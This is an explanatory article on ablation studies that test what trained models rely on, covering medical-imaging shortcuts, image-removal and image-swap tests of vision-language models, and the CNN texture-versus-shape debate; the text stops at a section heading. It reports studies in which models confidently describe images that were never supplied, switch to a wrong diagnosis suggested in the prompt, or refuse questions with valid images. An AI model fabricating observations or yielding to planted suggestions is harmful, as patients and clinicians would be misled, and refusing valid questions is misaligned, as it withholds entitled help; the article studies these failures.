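# Ablation Studies in Disputes over What a Trained Model Relies On

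## What it means to say a model relies on a signal

A hospital trains a model on chest X-rays, and it learns to distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. Researchers disagree about whether the model responds to the disease in the lungs or to traces the scanner left on the image.

Ablation studies are experiments meant to settle such disagreements. In an *ablation*, researchers remove or degrade something, such as part of an image, a kind of detail, a share of the training data or a component inside the model, and measure what changes.

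A *model* here is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input (an image, a passage of text) and returns an output, often a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs match known labels on a set of examples, but it doesn't specify which properties of the input the model should use. Any property that helps predict the label is a *cue*, whether or not people notice it. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model's makers claim it detects, so it may fail elsewhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists some from medical imaging: the site that took an X-ray, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgical markings on skin, and chest drains, which patients have because a doctor has already found something wrong.

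Many shortcuts exist because of a *confounder*, a factor linked to both the input and the label that creates an association between them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes an example from one hospital, where the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers and their patients had different rates of pneumonia. Neural networks could tell ward images from emergency images with 100% accuracy. The hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and they carried distinctive text, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand. A network trained to find pneumonia there could gain accuracy by learning which department had sent the image, although the 100% figure doesn't establish that any pneumonia model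 did so.

Most studies report performance either as accuracy, the share of cases a model labels correctly, or as *AUC* (also written AUROC), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The two measures can differ widely. If 95 out of 100 patients are healthy, a model that labels every patient healthy has 95% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

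### Availability, reliance and cause

People arguing about whether a model relies on the scanner or the lungs tend to confuse three claims that each need separate evidence: that the cue is available in the data, that this model relies on it, and that it reflects the real-world cause the authors name.

A cue is *available* if some model could learn to predict the label from it. Researchers can show this by training a model on the cue alone and checking whether it beats guessing on new cases. Success is little evidence about any other model. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), researchers could recover a brain scan's site (the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited) from the outputs of MRI networks even before pretraining, when the networks had learned nothing from scans. Scanner information inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses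 it for diagnosis. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) tests models with each scanner in turn treated as unseen, and separately measures how much scanner information each model's internal representation retains.

Even when several cues are equally good, networks have preferences among them. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports training runs in which more than one cue solved the task perfectly well, and the networks tended to take up colour before orientation. (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses the word "availability" for something closer to this, how readily a network picks up a cue as opposed to how well the cue predicts. Here it means only that the cue could serve.)

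*Reliance* is a property of one trained model. The model relies on a cue if changing that cue, and nothing else, would change its outputs. The direct test is to make that change, though keeping everything else the same is often hard. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a second method, which is to collect test cases where the cues disagree, such as scans of sick patients from the machine that usually scans healthy ones, and see which cue the model's answers follow. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, adds a third, which is to compare images of the same tissue from different scanners.

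A model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the target, so reliance does not imply availability. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features are exact copies of each other and unrelated to the target, and the model's output is the first minus the second. On ordinary data the output is always zero, but shuffling the first feature among the cases raises the model's mean squared error from 1 to 3. Training can produce this kind of dependence. When Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on simulated data, it acquired a term of the same form, 0.36 times one irrelevant feature minus 0.36 times its near-copy.

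Claims about the *cause* of a signal go beyond the model. Suppose an ablation shows convincingly that the pneumonia model relies on a cloudy patch in the lower lung. Pneumonia can cause such a patch, but so can fluid from a failing heart, and masking the patch can't show which one did. Finding out requires a separate diagnosis or an intervention. For example, if the hospital assigned patients to scanners at random, the scanner would no longer predict who was sick, and a model trained on those images would gain nothing from using it. Ewald and colleagues make a related point about treatment, that a patient's symptoms may predict a disease very well even though treating them does nothing to the disease.

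*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) formalizes these distinctions by defining four senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. It is statistically irrelevant if knowing it gives no information about the label, functionally irrelevant if the model's function never varies with it, and causally irrelevant if setting it by intervention leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. (In diagnosis, the disease usually causes what appears in the picture, not the reverse.) It is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it. Under randomization, statistical and causal irrelevance coincide, which is the formal reason the coin toss helps. Without such conditions, any two of the four senses can differ.

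### Two measures

X is a set of test inputs, f is the trained model, and a is an alteration to the inputs. The alteration may be *masking*, which covers a region of an image with a constant, noise or other content; *low-pass filtering*, which keeps only coarse structure, as blurring does; or *high-pass filtering*, which keeps only fine detail.

Fixed-model drop = accuracy of f on X − accuracy of f on a(X)

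Retrained drop = accuracy of f on X − accuracy of f_a on a(X)

Here f_a is a new model trained on altered data. The fixed-model drop describes f itself, while the retrained drop depends on the data and on the kind of model and training the researchers chose. The retrained drop measures the predictive information that the alteration removed and that a new model could not recover from what remained. It can be small even if f relied heavily on the removed cue.

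Even on ordinary data, a trained model can rely on a feature that a new model could do without. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values and queried the finished model, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new model on the shuffled data, presumably because the new model could use the time of year instead.

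An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Half the patients in a data set are sick. Two cues, A and B, each take the value +1 (pointing to sick) or −1 (pointing to healthy), and each agrees with the label 90% of the time. The cues are copies, so they are wrong about the same patients. Removing a cue means setting it to 0 for every patient. If a model's score is 0 for every patient, it gives them all the same default answer and gets half of them right.

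| Model | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A only | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Uses B only | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Adds A and B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| New model trained after each removal | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The three fixed models give the same answer for every patient on unaltered data, so no ordinary test, however large, can distinguish them. For the model that uses only A, the fixed-model drop for A is 40 points and the retrained drop is zero. Both numbers are correct, because this model relies on A but a model retrained without A can do the task equally well.

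The model that adds A and B is more likely to mislead an experimenter. Removing either cue alone doesn't lower its accuracy, so the experimenter might conclude that it uses neither. Yet its score for a patient with both cues at +1 falls from 2 to 1 when A is removed, so it relies on A by the definition above. Its accuracy doesn't drop because B alone keeps the score on the same side of zero. A drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence of reliance, provided the alteration changed nothing else, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence against it. Raskutti and colleagues describe a continuous version of this case, in which a function averages two identical features. Given either feature, the other adds nothing to prediction, but the function still varies with both.

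Hooker and Mentch write that the most reliable check they know for this kind of compensation is to remove or shuffle features in pairs and then retrain. This works in the example, where removing A and B together brings everything to 50%. But it scales poorly, since a hundred cues make 4,950 pairs, and it can miss cases where more than two cues back each other up.

The measured effect of removing a cue also depends on how it is removed. Suppose the experimenter shuffles A, giving each patient another patient's value. Half the time the shuffled value happens to match B, and the adding model is right 90% of the time. In the other half the cues cancel, and the model gives its default answer, which is right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore 70%, compared with 90% when A was fixed at 0. Shuffling can also produce combinations that never occur, such as Hooker and Mentch's example of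 pregnant men. A later section covers these out-of-distribution inputs, along with the missingness bias that a filler value can introduce.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the model's expected loss with the cue shuffled, divided by its ordinary loss. With the error rate as the loss, reliance on A is 5 for the model that uses only A (50% over 10%), 3 for the model that adds, and 1, meaning no reliance, for the model that uses only B. Because equally good models can differ this much, Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a chosen benchmark. They applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, whose workings they could not inspect. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them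 were probably not its dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relied on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS did.

### Clever Hans

Experiments with this logic are older than computers. In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans tapped out answers to sums, spelled words and gave the weekday of a given date, for strangers as well as for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he found out what the horse was responding to.

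Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests with number cards that only he could see, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that no person knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to rule out fatigue as the cause of the failures.

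Next he blocked the horse's view of the questioner with large blinders. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 tests when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 when he could. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the difference. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly misled everyone. Hans strained to look around them, and in 39 of 108 tests the observers could not tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those correctly, so anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

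Pfungst then watched von Osten and found the cue, a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. He would accept it only if two further conditions held. A questioner who suppressed the movement should get wrong answers, and one who made it deliberately should be able to stop the horse at will. He reported that both held.

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) surveys shortcut learning in machine learning. Hans was much like a model that has learned a shortcut. The numeral on the card was in front of him throughout, but he relied on the questioner's head movement, which matched the right answer only when the questioner knew it. Pfungst tested Hans without retraining him, so the tests were fixed-model ablations.

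## Taking the image away from models that answer medical questions

A *vision-language model* takes an image and text as input and replies in text. When someone asks it whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, its answer might depend on the image, but it might also depend on the wording of the question, the answer options, or how often pneumonia appeared in its training data. In the simplest fixed-model ablation, which resembles Pfungst's test with the blinders, researchers ask the trained model the same question with and without the image and compare the answers.

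Accuracy without the image measures how well a model can answer a given set of questions from text alone. The gain in accuracy from adding the image gives a lower bound on the number of answers that the image changes. Researchers can also keep the question the same and substitute another patient's image, which shows whether the answer changes with the image.

### Scores without the image

The result depends heavily on how much the text reveals about the answer. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested several models on 945 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question has a medical image and five possible answers, and many include a few lines about the patient. OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo did best, getting 63% right with image and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone.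 Human respondents averaged 49%.

The researchers then sorted the questions by length. When the text was as short as "What is the diagnosis?", the model often refused to answer without the image, and adding the text to the image didn't help. On the longest questions, the model scored well above humans with the text alone, and adding the image didn't help. Humans did no better on long questions than on short ones. Sometimes a single phrase was enough for the model to answer without the image. For a question about a rash shown under ultraviolet light, it answered "erythrasma", reasoning that ultraviolet light identifies that disease.

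Buckley and colleagues also altered the text and left the image unchanged. They took the 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image and added a remark in which an invented colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the suggested diagnosis in 68% of cases. The 100% slightly overstates the model's accuracy on these questions, since its answers varied from run to run and the researchers had picked questions it happened to get right. But random variation wouldn't move two thirds of the answers to the one wrong diagnosis suggested, so the model relied on the text even where the image had been enough.

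*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models. On questions from the *New England Journal*, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, it scored 86.6% with images and 82.9% without. Gu and colleagues then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing.

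The extra 18 points seem to have come from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The model had presumably been relying on familiar combinations of question and options. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%. The new options were no easier to rule out from the text, so the rise must have come from the image.

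Without the image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions, far below chance, because it mostly refused to answer. These tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that often refuses can look much more dependent on the image than one that guesses.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), measured how often models fail to refuse questions about a missing image. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them with no image attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan that did not exist. The researchers call such a description a *mirage*. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the mirage rate for most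 models rose to 90–100%.

They then ran four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro) on six *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. Three are medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine). MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME use video. The prompt was the same with and without the images, so it still included the instruction to answer from a picture when there was none. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

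This ratio overstates how much of the model's accuracy comes from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions are all yes-or-no, so a model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would still score about 50%, which is 63% of its original accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded the further accuracy that the images added. Counts elsewhere in the paper don't fit this for Gemini-3-Pro. It answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, which is 32%, and its score with them was 69%, so the images added 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 38% without images, and they added 40 points. (The counts may come from a separate run.)

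Without the image, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they didn't tell it. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5. The researchers infer that the model works in two different ways, and that when it behaves as if an image were present it picks up patterns that plain guessing misses. That may be right, but they tested only one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write out its reasons, which could have affected the score by itself. The results more strongly support a practical conclusion about benchmark design. Designers often ask a model to guess without the image so they can remove the questions it gets right, and on this evidence they will miss some questions that can be answered without the image.

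The study's most striking result came from a small language model that can't take images, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it ranked first, ahead of much larger vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

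This is a retrained ablation, and it shows that cues good enough to top the ranking are available in the text of ReXVQA. The comparison with the radiologists was uneven, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably hadn't practised on them. The result is also not evidence that the other models ignored the X-rays.

To get a fairer test of vision, the researchers deleted every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. This procedure, *B-Clean*, left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA to 15.4% on the cleaned version. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, although Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all of them.

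B-Clean deletes some questions only because a model guessed correctly. MicroVQA questions have five options, so if three models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of the benchmark even if the text didn't help at all. It actually deleted 77%, so the text does help, but by less than that figure suggests.

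The remaining questions are also a skewed sample. B-Clean removes questions that are easy to answer from the text, which may well be easier to answer from the image too. It keeps those that the models answered incorrectly from the text alone, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. So the fall from 61.5% to 15.4% doesn't measure how much of the original score came from text. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

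### What a high score without the image implies

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus responded to the chest X-ray result with "you know something is deeply wrong". *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) rejects the popular reading that models bypass the image, and blames benchmarks that let a model infer the answer from text. Asadi and colleagues are closer to this second view than their title suggests, since they write that they do not claim models never use images.

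The evidence so far supports the complaint about benchmarks. Success without the image shows that a model can answer those questions without it, but not what the model does when the image is there. Suppose two models both score 80% with images and 60% without. One uses the X-ray whenever it has one and relies on the text only when it doesn't. The other answers from the text whenever the text suggests an answer, and uses the X-ray only for the remaining questions. Removing the image can't distinguish them, though they would behave very differently with a patient whose X-ray contradicts the notes.

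In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, physicians got about 40% of cases right from the text alone and 79% once they had the images. Their keeping half their accuracy without the images is not a good reason to conclude that they ignore half the images they are shown. GPT-4o went from 71% to 85% when the images were added. It gained less than the physicians did, but it started from a much higher score.

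If adding the image raises GPT-5's score from 67.6% to 80.9%, the image changed its answer on at least 13% of the questions. The share of answers that depend on the image could be far higher, because a model may also use the image on questions it could have answered from the text alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone doesn't reveal whether an answer given with the image present came from the image. It labels such answers by comparing them with the model's answers without the image, a proxy with the same ambiguity.

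### Swapping the image

Swapping an image for another of the expected kind, instead of removing it, avoids refusals caused by a missing image. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% on the altered ones. The researchers interpreted the drop as a sign that models rely on brittle associations between images and answers.

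The same numbers are good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers. Since 83.3% of those matched the old key, at most 16.7% could have matched the new one. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so on at least 35% of the questions it changed to the answer that fitted the new image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with better controls. They assembled 2,548 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports, and from two data sets that other researchers had built on it. Of these, 1,852 ask whether a finding, such as fluid around the lung, is present. The rest ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. They tested eight systems: five vision-language models, two language models that received only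 the question, and RAD-DINO, an image network with a simple classifier on top, which received only the X-ray.

For each question about a finding, they replaced the X-ray twice, once with an X-ray from another patient with the same label for that finding and once with one from a patient with the opposite label. They then counted how many of a system's originally correct answers changed. The same-label swap is the control. A model whose answers change erratically with any new image will also change some answers under the opposite-label swap, so the relevant measure is the difference between the two rates.

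| System | Input | Accuracy, original X-rays | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| RAD-DINO | X-ray only | 72.2% (findings only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
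| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered Yes to every question regardless of the X-ray. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one, so something in the picture other than the finding was affecting its answers. The top four systems in the table clearly use the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers even after a swap to an opposite-label X-ray made those answers wrong.

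The share of correct answers a model keeps can overstate how many come from the text. RAD-DINO never receives the question, yet it kept 40% of its correct answers, because it misreads many X-rays or leans towards one answer for a given finding. The three vision-language models kept between 46% and 52%, and poor reading of X-rays could explain most of that, with the text explaining little.

The study also shows what can go wrong when researchers remove the image instead. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three vision-language models that use the image then answered No whenever they answered a question about a finding. (Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, on the grounds that the photograph contained no chest.) They therefore kept only the correct answers that were No, between 25% and 41% of the total. That figure depends on a model's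 default answer and on how many questions have No as the right answer, so it is almost no help in judging how the model treats a real X-ray. With no image at all, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers and MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 42%, although the opposite-label swap changed their answers at fairly similar rates.

The mix of labels distorts ordinary accuracy in the same way. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no X-rays, outscored two of the vision-language models overall. It scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present, but a system that always answered Yes would have scored 100%. On another 80 such cases, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% and the best of three radiologists scored 81%. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and no system exceeded 73%.

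Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging accuracy on the Yes cases and accuracy on the No cases, so any constant answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that require the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B, the best vision-language model in the study, reached 63.4%, and MedGemma-27B-text reached 53.0%. Seeing the X-ray thus added about ten points.

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. All eight systems behaved as they had before, though this was guaranteed for the two that receive no image. The four systems that use the image changed between 50% and 69% of their correct answers when the label flipped, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 9%.

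### What a swap leaves open

A swap can show that the answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image. Two patients with opposite labels for pneumonia also differ in their other diseases, in the tubes and wires on their chests, and often in how the hospital took the X-ray. A model that had learned to recognise X-rays from portable machines could pass the test. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the 680 questions where both replacement X-rays had the same view as the original (front to back or back to front), the gap between the two swaps shrank from 23–42 points to 16–34 for the models that used the image. The gap is still substantial, but matching the view removes only one of many possible confounders.

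In a direct test of location, a black rectangle covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 34% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 30% of Gemma-4-26B's and 18% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. A rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed between 3% and 10%.

These rates don't look low when compared with people's. On 100 X-rays covered in the same way, one radiologist changed 38% of the answers that had been correct and another changed 13%. Evidence of a disease often extends beyond the box. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of the boxes, and one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, while the other judged that only 47 did.

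In longer questions, a swapped image can also contradict the text. If the notes describe a child and the X-ray shows an adult, the best response is probably to point out the mismatch, but a test that scores only the diagnosis would count that as a failure. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to respond this way and tests them with the right image, a blank image, and an image of the same kind from another question. The training eliminated mirages on blank images, but the models also refused some questions with valid images. Most of the remaining mirages occurred with images from other questions, so a model that has learned to refuse every blank image can still sometimes describe another patient's X-ray as if it were the right one.

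## Do image classifiers go by texture or by shape?

Researchers have argued for years about what visual information networks use to classify ordinary photographs. When a network labels a photograph "cat", for example, it may be responding to the animal's outline or to its fur.

Most of the argument concerns *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. Researchers often train them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. On the usual account, the early layers detect edges, later layers assemble these into parts of an object, such as a car's wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise the whole object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that the networks mostly recognise surface patterns instead.

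Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks' accuracy fell far below that of people. They did not consider this result decisive, because the networks had never seen line drawings and might have failed for that reason alone. They wanted more natural-looking images in which shape and texture matched different categories.

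### The cue-conflict test

The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 textures, three per category. The elephant textures were patches of skin, and the bottle textures were many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

Next they used *style transfer*, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. This gave 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, and the networks classified the same images. The score counts only answers that match one of the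 two cues:

Shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network labels 20 images by shape, 60 by texture and 20 by something else, its shape share is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

People had a shape share of 95.9%. The four networks had shares of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another group of people, told to ignore the shape and answer by texture, still strongly favoured shape.

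Geirhos and colleagues followed this with a retrained ablation. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape share on the cue-conflict images was 81%. They also tested a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted pictures when it was trained and tested on those. So small patches are often enough to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures, and a CNN can learn to use shape when they aren't. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data rather than being built into the networks.

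### Preference and dependence

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a forced choice between two cues shows only which cue the network follows when they conflict, and doesn't measure how much of its accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on each.

The cue-conflict test shows that the model relies on texture to some extent, since changing the texture in a cat image changes the answer. But a model's preference between cues can differ greatly from its dependence on them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model adds up points for each category and answers with the highest total. A clear texture gives its category 3 points, and a clear local shape gives its category 2. Given a clear cat shape with a clear elephant texture, the model answers "elephant" every time, so its shape share is 0%. Suppose also that in 100 ordinary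 photographs the shape is clear far more often than the texture, and that the model is wrong whenever no category gets any points.

| Ordinary photographs (invented) | Number | Right, unaltered | Right, texture removed | Right, local shape removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues clear | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Only local shape clear | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Only texture clear | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither clear | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
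| Total | 100 | 95 | 90 | 40 |

The model keeps 95% of its accuracy without texture but only 42% without local shape, even though it classifies by texture whenever the two cues conflict. The cue-conflict test can't show this because both cues are supposed to be clear in its images.

Burgert and colleagues also criticise the images, because the repainted textures carry colour and pieces of contour as well as texture, and style transfer spreads them over the background, so they cover more of the picture than the object does. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues fits the second complaint. When they filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white, the networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly. The icons that human participants clicked on showed the objects' outlines, which may have nudged people towards shape.

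### Suppressing one cue at a time

As an alternative, Burgert and colleagues used fixed-model ablations on images without any conflict. They chose two alterations for each cue.

| Cue | Main alteration | Second alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cut the image into square tiles and shuffle them | Rotate each tile in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges | Gaussian blur, a form of low-pass filtering |
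| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Shuffle the red, green and blue channels |

Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of large tiles disturbs an image's *global shape*, meaning its overall outline. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up *local shape*, meaning parts such as ears and wheels. The reported measure is retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

The test set had 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of a given photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose a category from a written list or pressed a "not clear" button. The researchers also tested 12 networks: eight CNNs and four vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. Two of the CNNs were ResNet-50s, one with basic training and one with a modern recipe that alters the training images more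 heavily.

| Retained accuracy | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
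| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Suppressing local shape reduced accuracy the most, both for every network and for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this dependence. The order was the same across the full 1,000 ImageNet categories, where a ResNet-50 retained 24% of its accuracy on average after the 6-by-6 shuffle and 62% after the bilateral filter. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88% of the categories. As one might expect, the network depended unusually little on local shape for categories such as zebra, corn and spider's web.

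### Unequal damage

The comparison is fair only if the alterations are about equally severe, and by Burgert and colleagues' own measurements they weren't. The researchers used measures of fine detail and of edges to score how much texture and shape each alteration left in the 800 images. The 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore perform much worse on the shuffled images than on the filtered ones. The researchers acknowledge that they reduced each cue without eliminating it.

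Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, they copied the tile borders from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8-by-8 grid, the borders alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's retained accuracy to 54%, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. For ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 91% and 35%. As they say, shuffling clearly does more damage than the borders alone, but for the ResNet-50 the borders did about half as much damage as the full shuffle. Some of the borders' damage is probably a real loss of shape, since they also interrupt contours. Smoothing can add artefacts too.

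A third limit on the comparison between networks is that the modern training recipe erases rectangles from some training images and pastes in pieces of others, which is a little like shuffling tiles. The improvement from 28% to 62% may therefore come partly from practice with chopped-up pictures. The scoring rule also matters somewhat. An answer counted only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the highest-scoring category instead, the basic ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36%.

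Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They computed a fixed set of hand-designed measurements for each image, recording the strength of patterns of different sizes in different places. They then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories on unaltered images. Their index of damage is

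J = scatter between categories ÷ scatter within categories

Damage = 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(unaltered images)

An alteration scores 0 if it leaves the categories as well separated as before. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur and shape by warping the image. They varied the strength of both alterations and compared them at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under the blur than under the warping. This suggests that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape.

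The matching may not have produced this reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled tiles with a smooth warp, which disturbs shape more gently, and that change could account for much of the difference from the earlier result. Even at a single pair of settings that they had not matched, four of the five CNNs did worse under the blur than under the warp. ResNet-50, for instance, retained 64% under the blur and 72% under the warp. Gaussian blur also weakens contours, so some of the loss under blur may reflect a loss of shape. The damage scores are comparable only if the hand-designed measurements capture roughly the information that a CNN uses. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and measurements they used.

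### Problems with the shape share

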